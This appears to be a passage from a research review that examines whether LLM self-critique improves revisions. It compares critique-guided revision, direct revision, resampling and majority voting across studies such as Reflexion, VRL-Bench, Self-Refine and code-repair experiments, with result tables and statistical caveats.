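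The two papers disagree about small models. In *Constitutional AI*, small models were the ones that benefited from critiques. In the summarisation paper, they gained little or nothing from revision with or without a critique, and they were exceptionally bad at revision with a critique when they had to replace the draft. Bilal and colleagues agree with the first result and suggest that critiques are especially useful for weaker models, whose first-pass reasoning is less stable. Both results could hold if a critique mainly helps models that are strong enough to follow it but too weak to do without it. That range would depend on the task, since removing tips for theft is easier than noticing what a summary left out.

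### Repeated mistakes in an open-ended task

A model that uses its critique should stop making the mistake it has just criticised. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this with eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents. The models' items also had to have a tempting wrong answer, and they could not copy existing items.

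Three language models graded the results, and 59 of 256 items passed. The models then replaced the items that had failed, in four separate conditions. In a plain retry, the model simply wrote replacements. In the others, it first reflected on the failure and then had its own keywords, instructions or explanation in view. The published counts imply these results for the 197 failed items:

| Reflection in view | Valid replacement | Failed again | Failed again in the same way |
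|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain retry) | 54 | 143 | 127 |
| Keywords | 51 | 146 | 122 |
| Instructions | 47 | 150 | 127 |
| Explanation | 69 | 128 | 108 |

All four conditions raised the pass rate, from 23% to about 44% on average. It could not have fallen, because only failed items went back to the model. Keywords and instructions brought no measurable improvement over the plain retry. The explanation probably did help, since it produced 15 more valid items than the plain retry and was significantly better overall, although its advantage was not significant within six of the eight models.

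Of the 567 replacements that failed again, 484 (85.36%) had the same category of fault as the first attempt, such as copying a known item. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from chance, because the model writes another item and it sometimes happens to be valid. The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it looks, partly because it leaves out the 221 replacements that succeeded. The models also failed in only a few ways, so randomly shuffling the fault categories would produce a match in 74.69% of cases, about 61 fewer replacements than observed.

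Even that excess may come from differences between the models. If one model tends to copy and another tends to overcomplicate its items, each will repeat its own fault more often than a shuffle across all models predicts, whether or not it uses its reflection.

The task also limits how much a critique can help, because the model writes a new item instead of repairing the old one, and an exact account of the old item's fault may not apply to the new one. Pass rates rose by 31 points when the models could reuse existing trick questions from outside the test and by 11 points when they had to invent new ones. This fits the idea that success depended on how easily another attempt could produce a valid item.

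In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned that a widely shared riddle about lily pads was not part of the test, then offered it as its item. The riddle is a standard item of the test, but on the second attempt the model gave the same justification and offered it again. Its output repeated the rule against copying but relied on this factual error, so the run can't show whether a correct critique would have helped.

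### Restarting without notes

The notes in *Reflexion* looked useful partly because restarting without them recovered none of the failed HotPotQA questions. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) revisited this experiment with GPT-4o-mini, which recovered 14 of its 64 initial failures without any notes. After five trials, it had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly without notes and 49 with them.

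Their main experiment used three newer models on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both conditions shared the first trial of each task. If that trial failed, the model had up to five more, either with its notes or with no memory of the earlier trials.

| Task | Model | No notes | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
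| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

Reflexion did better than restarting without notes in four settings and worse in two, but only the 16-point gain is clearly more than luck. In that setting, the model completed 19 shopping tasks with notes that it failed without them, and 3 without notes that it failed with them. Bai, Miao and colleagues also adapted two later methods, in which the model keeps a running cheat sheet or playbook of lessons from its failures. Neither beat restarting without notes in every setting.

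The paper's own method, VEX², did perform better in all six comparisons, although the two intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. In VEX², after each failure, the model lists several possible plans, divides the remaining trials among them and writes guidance for the next trial.

These results count against the claim that written reflection is generally better than trying again, but they do not show that the text is irrelevant. On WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX completed 39% of the tasks with the cheat sheet, 50% with no notes and 58% with VEX². If the content of the notes made no difference, the cheat sheet and VEX² should have produced about the same score. Extra text and computation could also affect the scores, but they would have to lower the score with the cheat sheet and raise it with VEX².

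### What an average can hide

Suppose critiques fix the answers to 30 of 200 tasks and spoil the answers to 30 others. The average effect is zero, but the critiques changed the outcome of 60 tasks. A study could therefore find no average difference between critiqued and direct revision even if the content of the critiques had a large effect, because the good and bad critiques cancelled out.

Bai, Miao and colleagues found a pattern like this when they revisited the 134 household tasks from *Reflexion*, again with GPT-4o-mini. The model completed 102 tasks with notes and 100 without them, but it completed 15 tasks only with notes and 13 only without. The researchers argue that a note can preserve a useful lesson but can also keep the model on a wrong approach that it would abandon if it started fresh.

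The counts alone don't establish that the notes have cancelling effects, because two runs without notes would also succeed on partly different tasks. To tell cancelling effects from randomness, an experimenter would have to repeat the run without notes and see how much the two runs without notes differ.

There is better evidence that the notes changed the model's behaviour. In some runs, the model saw its notes before only some of the trials. On the household tasks, it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 37.6% of the trials without notes and 10.9% of those with them. Exact repeats never succeeded, so avoiding them should help. But across all the runs, only 137 of the 704 changed sequences succeeded. The notes made the model less likely to repeat a failed sequence but didn't reliably lead it to one that worked, and simply telling it to do something different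 might have had the same effect.

In the summarisation experiment, revisions seemed to improve when the best of a model's critiques were selected, which could not happen if all the critiques were equally useless. This is a further sign that critiques differ in value, but the results are noisy, so it is suggestive at most.

### Direct revision as an unwritten critique

Direct revision is also an imperfect control. A model asked only to revise may still work out what is wrong with its draft and fix it without writing the fault down. In that case, the revision still depends on a diagnosis, and its success shows only that the diagnosis did not have to be written out separately.

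Saunders and colleagues provide some support for this possibility. They compared how well their models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw, and concluded that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. A direct revision could draw on that knowledge. The researchers also trained these models to critique and revise jointly, and collected the human critiques and revisions at the same time. The models may therefore have learned direct revision from people who had just worked out what was wrong.

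A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the hidden critique can be actual text. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often such text corrects a first answer. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first of these answers as reflection.

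More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training on examples with more reflection improved two smaller models by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

The rate of correction is low partly because the first answer was often right and needed no correction. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it reached its first answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its first answers were therefore wrong, and further reflection would have corrected a net fifth of them. This estimate is rough because the program that detects first answers can make mistakes, but the effect is more useful than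 the 2% suggests.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less spontaneous correction. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, checked its answers, it corrected only five wrong ones, and all five changes concerned formatting. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. The researchers then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or a similar model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer and prompted the model to consider what had caused the error, what it might have done instead and how to change its approach. Prompting this richer reflection could improve correction, so these models can sometimes criticise an answer usefully even when they don't do so on their own.

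These findings weaken the idea of a hidden critique but don't rule it out. If reflection seldom corrects a finished answer, it probably contributes little to direct revisions by such models. However, the figures of Kang and colleagues don't capture cases where a model notices a slip partway through and fixes it before reaching an answer. Their models also reflected without being asked, whereas a request to revise suggests that there is an error to find.

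In the 2022 experiments, the models wrote their revisions immediately after the request, so any hidden diagnosis took place inside the network, where nobody could read it. Reasoning models make it easier to test whether such a diagnosis occurs. An experimenter could ask for a direct revision, check the reasoning for criticism of the draft, and compare the result with runs of similar length in which the model must solve the problem afresh. If direct revision worked well mainly when the reasoning identified a real fault, the gain would depend on a critique that the experimenter had not requested.

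## The case that content helps only when it brings new information

Suppose a model wrongly associates a politician with Boston and gives Boston as her birthplace. When the same model critiques this answer, it draws on the same association, so it will probably approve the answer. If it does reject Boston, it has no better city to suggest. The correct city has to come from another source, such as a reference work, a stronger model or an answer key.

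The third view applies the lesson of this case more generally. A self-critique draws on the same knowledge as the draft, so when that knowledge caused the error, the critique cannot supply what is missing. Its content should therefore help when it includes a test result, a stronger model's judgement or part of the right answer. It should also help when a fault is easier to spot than to avoid, because the model's own knowledge is then enough. This could explain why the results so far conflict. In *DecompGym*, for example, retries did far better when a separate judge had named the broken rule.

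*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls circularity the main difficulty of self-critique. Some direct evidence suggests that a model has the same blind spots when it checks an answer as when it writes one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models judged whether solutions were correct, and they often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning. A check by a model from another family was often more useful than a self-check. Stronger models tended to be worse at checking their own work and better at checking work from other families, so making models more capable may not remove the problem.

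### The argument in terms of information

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, put the argument in terms of entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. If x is the task, d the model's own draft and Y the right answer, the claim is roughly that

H(Y | x, d) = H(Y | x)

The model produced the draft from the task and its own random choices, so rereading the draft should not reduce uncertainty about the right answer. The same would hold for a critique the model writes itself.

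Taken strictly, this argument implies that step-by-step reasoning is useless, since that adds no new information either. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty about it. Real models fail such problems because they make mistakes in the working, and more working can correct these without any new facts.

Tao and colleagues tested the claim with direct revisions. Five models and a group of non-experts answered questions, then saw their answers again and could keep or change them. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, each model's accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points, while the people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. In a second task, guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, all five models' errors grew on the second pass, while the people's average error shrank.

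The results for the models fit the argument, but a second look helped people even though they had no outside information either. A lack of new information therefore can't be the whole reason the models failed to improve. People may put more work into a second pass or be better at telling which of their answers are likely to be wrong. The experiment also had no written critiques, so it tests only the revision step.

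### Mistakes a model can find by itself

Huang and colleagues report a case in which GPT-3.5 corrected a mistake without help. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. The model first removed a quarter of the guests, which left 12, and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags and a cost of $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it misdescribed the mistake but correctly calculated that Christina needed 12 bags, and it revised the cost to $24. It already had all the information it needed and had only accounted for the absent guests twice.

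Such slips are one objection to the third view. Another is that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, which *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls verification asymmetry. The Game of 24, one of the examples that Kamoi and colleagues discuss, illustrates this. A player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, it takes some searching to find a solution such as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, but only simple addition to see that 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 is wrong because it makes 27.

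Lists are another example, because checking each item separately breaks a hard task into easier ones. A model asked to name politicians born in New York may include someone born elsewhere, then give the right birthplace when it checks that person separately. Kamoi and colleagues accept that self-correction can work in these cases, but they consider them exceptional and compare self-correction in the Game of 24 to having a strong outside tool.

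An easy check may also give the reviser very little content. Finding that an expression makes 27 does not reveal one that makes 24. The critic has then produced its own correctness signal without much of a diagnosis, and the revision could improve for the reasons the second view gives.

### Self-correction without outside signals

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They argue that, with a good prompt, the first answer should already be about the best the model can do. A critique then adds text that doesn't help the model answer the question any better and may steer it away from its first answer. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% with its first drafts, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two.

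One of their experiments also shows how new information can enter a loop unnoticed. In a task from *Self-Refine*, a model must write a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly state that all of them were required, but the critic looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran this loop with GPT-3.5, it raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8%, and the loop lowered this to 75.1%. The critique in the original loop had useful content, but much of it was a requirement that the first prompt should have stated clearly.

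Kamoi and colleagues turned this into a general test. A loop should start from the best draft the available information allows, so if the critic can search the web, the drafter should be able to as well. Giving only the critic a code interpreter is fairer, since a program has to be written before anyone can run it. They reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Models could usually use reliable outside feedback when it was available. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing good feedback.

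That survey mostly predates reasoning models, but developers appear to have accepted its conclusion. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new system it covers bases its critiques on an external signal, such as the result of running a program, and papers on self-correction without such a signal have become rare.

The later evidence is mixed. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on samples of about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over a range of models, the baseline scored 80.8% on HotPotQA, while Reflexion scored 69.5% without outside tools and 88.0% with them. On school maths, the baseline scored 86.5%, while Reflexion scored 67.6% without tools and 89.9% with them.

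But *Self-Refine*, which used no tools, also improved on the baseline in all six datasets where Tie and colleagues tested it. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. The baseline was below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options, so part of the gain may be format correction. The gains on the other datasets were between 1 and 8 points. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), one self-critique raised the accuracy of o3-mini and o4-mini by 2–5% on 40 problems, which is one or two problems.

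The effect of precise outside information can be far larger. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems against checklists of about ten items each. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points over five turns of revision. Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4% when it was given the items it had missed. Such models can clearly use accurate feedback. But the same items determined the score, and Lee and colleagues wrote many of them from reference answers, so naming a missed item could give away part of the answer.

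### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of self-written and outside critiques. They used thirteen open-weight models from Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. In each run, one model (the student) drafted and revised the answers, and another (the teacher) critiqued them. Each model also served as its own teacher. The tasks were 512 olympiad-level maths problems (Omni-MATH), 512 programming problems (Codeforces), 300 language puzzles that require working out new rules (Linguini) and 400 grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

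The student had up to ten attempts, and an automatic verifier ended the run at the first correct one. After a failure, the student continued in one of three ways:

- In an unguided retry, it saw its last attempt and a request to revise it and produce a corrected solution.
- With self-feedback, the same model first acted as teacher and wrote a message about the most important mistake.
- With the best external feedback, that message came from whichever of the thirteen models led to the highest final score for this student.

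| Task set | Unguided retry | Self-feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

These are the average shares of problems solved within ten attempts. The verifier protects correct answers, so false flips don't affect these figures. Retrying without guidance improved on the first attempt roughly half as much as retrying with the best teacher. Averaged over all student-teacher pairs, the second attempt alone produced 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, depending on the task set.

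Cupiał and colleagues conclude that self-feedback adds little to unguided retries, while feedback from the best teachers adds a lot. They report in the text that self-feedback lowered final accuracy on Linguini by 1.2 points, but their table of averages shows a rise of 0.6 points, which matches the average of the thirteen individual results. The figure in the text is either wrong or from an earlier version of the data.

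Some of the lead in the best-teacher column will be luck, because the researchers chose the best of thirteen teachers after seeing the scores. In a few cases, the best teacher was the student itself. But luck can't account for the largest differences. Llama-8B solved 20.7% of the maths problems with its own feedback and 51.8% with feedback from Gemma4-26B.

### Self-feedback model by model

The averages hide large differences in both directions. On Omni-MATH, self-feedback beat the unguided retry for six models, lost to it for six and made no difference for one:

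| Student | First attempt | Unguided retry | Self-feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 4.1% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3B | 9.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B | 10.7% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 51.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 29.1% | 48.4% | 44.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 45.9% | 56.6% | 52.9% | 66.4% |
| Gemma4-26B | 24.0% | 49.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 44.5% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
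| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.7% | 22.3% | 25.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.8% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8% | 34.4% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.5% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.2% | 65.1% | 60.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.9% | 67.8% | 61.5% | 69.7% |

The first column comes from the self-feedback runs. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, account for most of the average advantage of self-feedback, which falls from 4.7 points to about 1.2 without them.

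"Adds little" describes the average fairly, but not several of the stronger models. The two larger Gemma models and the three larger Qwen models did better with self-feedback on all four task sets. On Omni-MATH and Linguini, the teacher had no outside information about the error, yet these five models gained an average of about 16 and 7 points, respectively, over the unguided retry. These averages are somewhat inflated because the five models were selected after the results were known. Strength doesn't fully explain the gains, since GPT-OSS-120B had the best first attempts at maths but lost 6.3 points with self-feedback.

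These gains are a problem for the strict version of the third view, but at least two explanations do not require a good diagnosis of the mathematics. The first is that self-feedback adds computation. As teacher, the model rereads the problem and the draft and may reason at length before it writes its message, so it can pass the result of new work to the reviser even without new facts. An unguided retry skips this step, and no condition replaced the feedback with a placebo.

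The second is that many of the first attempts may have failed for reasons other than mathematics. Qwen3.5-27B solved 13.5% of the problems at first and 72.5% within ten attempts. Each answer was limited to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and a model that reasons at length could reach that limit before stating its final answer. A message pointing this out could help a great deal without offering any insight into the problem. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump on the second attempt can be a sign of a formatting problem, but it is uncertain whether that was the cause here.

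On the other two task sets, self-feedback did include outside information. The Codeforces teacher received the results of running the program, and the ARC-AGI-1 teacher received the differences between the submitted grid and the right one. On Codeforces, self-feedback beat the unguided retry for ten of the thirteen models, including both GPT-OSS models, which had done worse with self-feedback on Omni-MATH and Linguini. The third view predicts this reversal, although the task sets differ in other ways too.

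The ARC-AGI-1 average overstates the benefit of self-feedback. Gemma4-31B reached 74.8% with self-feedback and 21.5% without it, but its first-attempt scores in those runs were 53.3% and 10.5%. Feedback cannot have caused that initial gap, because none had been given yet. This model accounts for about 4.1 points of self-feedback's 8.7-point average lead.

### New information and better critiques

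A teacher can improve a critique by adding information the student lacks or by putting information they share in a more useful form, and the two are easy to confuse. For instance, if both have learned a formula, a clear reminder to apply it adds no new information but may still fix the answer.

The comparison between self-feedback and the best teacher can't separate the two. On Omni-MATH and Linguini, every teacher saw the same problem and draft as the student. A stronger teacher may know more mathematics, reason more carefully or write more clearly, and changing the teacher changes all of these at once. They combine in one published conversation about a grid puzzle, where Gemma4-31B had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross and reflected two of them instead of rotating them. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, listed the correct rotation for each arm, and the next attempt succeeded. Both models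 had seen the examples that implied the rule, but the student had not worked it out.

Good teaching seems to require more than knowledge. Gemma4-26B was the best maths teacher for ten of the thirteen students, although it solved only about 24% of the problems on its first attempt. On Omni-MATH, first-attempt scores predicted teaching success only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. In 41% of comparable pairs, the teacher with the lower score got better results. However, if the token limit lowered some first-attempt scores, those scores are a poor measure of what a teacher knows.

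Gains depended more on the student than on the teacher. Differences between students accounted for at least about 80% of the variation in gains on each task set, partly because the students ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters and partly because some students fail to use good feedback. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68.3% and gained 12.9 points on average over all teachers, while Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%. For a given student, the best teacher still led to a final score 9 to 16 points higher, on average, than the worst teacher did.

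Another set of runs comes closer to isolating the effect of new information. Cupiał and colleagues kept the four Gemma models as students and teachers and changed only what the teacher could see. The teacher was given nothing extra, the final answer or a full solution, and was told not to reveal the answer to the student. Each score below is the share of problems solved by a given attempt, averaged over all ten attempts, so solving problems earlier raises the score.

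| Task set | Nothing extra | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | – | 55.6% |
| Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3% | 32.8% | – |

New information had a large effect on the language puzzles in Linguini, where the share solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. A teacher that can't solve a puzzle can give little help without the answer. The effect was smallest on Codeforces, where teachers already had the test results. This pattern is roughly what the third view predicts. But on Omni-MATH, a full solution helped no more than the final answer, so more information doesn't always produce a better critique.

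Some teachers may also have leaked the answer. In an audit of Omni-MATH and Linguini with Gemma4-26B as the student, another language model judged that at most 5% of any teacher's messages revealed confidential information. But a student can receive nine messages on one problem. If each message had an independent 5% chance of a leak, a student that received all nine would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Part of the gain on Linguini could therefore come from copying.

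Even without leaks, these runs don't measure the effect of better wording, because a teacher that knows the answer will write critiques that differ in many other ways too. To measure it, an experimenter would have to rephrase each critique without changing its facts.

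## Does critique-guided revision beat simply sampling again?

Critique-guided revisions should beat an equal number of fresh attempts if the critique produces the gain, but should do no better if the gain comes from trying again. Fresh attempts are a strong baseline because the chance that at least one succeeds rises with each attempt, even though each is made without information from the others.

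Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but eight attempts include a success 83% of the time.

The formula applies to one task at a time, because p differs between tasks. If p is 0.4 for half of the tasks and zero for the rest, the average is still 20%, but eight attempts solve only 49% of the tasks. A critique can help most where p is zero, because fresh attempts never succeed there, as with the labelling mistake that Claude Sonnet 5 kept making in *DecompGym*.

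### Repair and resampling in small code models

Verma compared critique-guided revision with resampling on the 378 short Python tasks of MBPP+, using versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. If the first program failed, the model had up to eight retries and stopped at the first success. There were four conditions. One was blind resampling. In the other three, the model saw its latest failed program and either a bare notice of failure, the test results, or the test results with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting. The figures in brackets are total output tokens across all tasks.

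| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% (63k) | 77.8% (76k) | 82.0% (49k) |
| Failed program, notice of failure | 68.8% (90k) | 70.9% (89k) | 80.2% (59k) |
| Failed program, test results | 68.8% (129k) | 73.5% (84k) | 81.0% (55k) |
| Failed program, test results, written diagnosis | 68.8% (345k) | 74.3% (284k) | 82.8% (122k) |

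Revision guided by a written diagnosis, which is the self-critique here, scored 6.1 points (23 tasks) lower than blind resampling with the smallest model (p = 0.006). With the 3B model it scored 3.5 points lower, which could be due to chance. With the 7B model it was ahead by three tasks, a difference also well within chance, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The test results came from the same tests that scored the programs, so any leak of the answers would have favoured repair. Showing the failed program with only a notice of failure also lowered scores in another family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B compared with blind resampling. Not all small models show this penalty, though. İşcan found that resampling tied with retries that showed the failed program and its test results.

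Over six combinations of model and numerical precision, Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt accuracy and the size of the penalty, with better models losing less. This is partly because the weakest model failed 80% of the tasks at first and the strongest 29%, so the weakest had far more tasks on which a bad retry strategy could lower its score. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty was 14% to 18% in the four weakest combinations, 11% in the next and 7% in the strongest. So the penalty seems to shrink for better models, but less smoothly than the correlation suggests.

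### Anchoring

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, the psychological term for the influence of early information on later judgements. A model that sees its failed program tends to edit it, even when the whole approach is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, consecutive programs were 0.30 to 0.38 more similar when the model saw its previous attempt than under blind resampling. Near-identical programs (similarity above 0.95) made up 33–68% of these retries, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling. Compared with test results alone, the written diagnosis lowered similarity by 0.11, 0.04 and 0.12 in the three models and made near-identical programs roughly a third less common.

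Longer prompts are probably not the cause. When Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, accuracy did not change measurably. But those programs were correct, so the test does not show whether wrong code from another source would do as much harm as the model's own.

A correct revision can be nearly identical to the original answer. The right fix for the `total` function, for example, only changes `n` to `n + 1`. Anchoring is plausibly part of the explanation, but with the 1.5B model, the written diagnosis weakened anchoring without raising the number of tasks solved, so weakening it is evidently not enough to improve the results.

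More detailed feedback may strengthen it. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) gave Llama models different amounts of detail about why a program had failed. The more detail they received, the more the models' successive programs resembled each other. The table shows the share of competitive programming problems solved when a model writes up to three programs and submits one.

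| Feedback between programs | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (three fresh programs) | 27.3% | 11.9% |
| Pass or fail | 28.8% | 10.9% |
| Failed tests | 29.5% | 10.9% |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5% | 10.7% |
| Debugger trace | 26.5% | 9.9% |

The set has only 165 problems, so the 3-point spread for the larger model is about five problems. The differences are too small to rank the kinds of feedback, but no kind was clearly better than sampling three fresh programs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models mostly failed because they did not know how to solve the problem. If so, details about a bug would help little.

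Results for larger models were mixed. Revising after seeing the failed tests lowered GPT-4o's score from 27.6% to 23.1% but raised Llama 3.1 405B's from 32.9% to 35.4%. When the researchers also prompted the models to reason about the problem, revision scored 31.5% and 40.1%, respectively, compared with 29.0% and 31.8% for fresh programs written with such prompts. But the comparison matched only the number of programs and did not account for any extra reasoning between attempts.

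### Many drafts with one repair each

Resampling and repair can also work together. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models explain why a program failed its tests and then repair it. They compared this with sampling an equal number of fresh programs on 300 programming problems from the APPS dataset. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failed one once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of fresh sampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97.

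This fits Verma's result, because that loop used all its retries on one chain of programs. A poor first draft matters less if the model has nine others to repair.

Revision can also solve problems that fresh attempts miss. Zheng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B 200 times on each problem in a large training set, with up to three programs per run. The model solved 7,238 problems, 1,105 of them only with a revision and 485 only with a first program. The revisions had additional attempts and reasoning prompts, so these counts don't show which method is better, but they suggest that the two are partly complementary.

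Olausson and colleagues also provide strong evidence that the content of a critique matters. They took 40 failed GPT-4 programs and collected two explanations of each failure from GPT-4 and two from human programmers. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. Repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. The programmers could build on GPT-4's explanations, so they were partly correcting its critiques. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

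For three of the 40 programs, all 25 repairs based on one of GPT-4's explanations passed, and none based on the other did. The program, the test error and the reviser were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the explanation.

These counts also show why repeatedly repairing one draft adds little. If every repair had an independent 33.3% chance of success, almost every set of 25 would contain at least one success. Instead, 41 of the 80 sets based on GPT-4's explanations contained none, and another 23 contained at least 23. Some programs were hard to repair, but a bad explanation can also cause every repair based on it to fail.

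### Equal attempts and equal computation

Whether revision wins can depend on how the experimenter defines an equal budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh attempt takes 300 output tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. A revision succeeds 30% of the time but takes 600 output tokens, half of them for the critique. The model must also read the task (200 tokens), the draft and the critique, which brings the total for each revision to 1,900 tokens, compared with 500 for a fresh attempt. If all attempts are independent, four revisions compare with fresh attempts as follows:

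| Budget held equal | Fresh attempts | Four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 59% (4 attempts) | 76% |
| Output tokens (2,400) | 83% (8 attempts) | 76% |
| Input and output tokens (7,600) | 96% (15 attempts) | 76% |

Revision beats resampling when both get the same number of attempts, but loses when both get the same number of tokens. Counting input tokens the same as output tokens probably overstates their cost, since providers usually charge less for input. Resampling is also faster, because fresh attempts can run in parallel while a revision has to wait for its critique.

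Olausson and colleagues repeated their comparison with a budget measured in generated tokens and saw broadly the same trends, although repair looked somewhat worse when the model worked through its drafts one by one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the best number of rounds depended on whether the budget was counted in runs or in programs. More rounds kept improving the success rate per ten runs, but with a fixed budget of 100 programs, more than three rounds per run was wasteful.

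*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared *Self-Refine* with repeated sampling on mathematics, matching the number of output tokens. In repeated sampling, the model solves a problem several times and returns the most common answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. The experiment ran three rounds of *Self-Refine* with Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

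| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote, same output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

*Self-Refine* scored lower than the majority vote in all six rows, and the gap was statistically significant in three. In five rows, it scored exactly the same as a single answer, despite using roughly five or six times as many tokens. The extra tokens would have been better used to sample more answers and take a majority vote.

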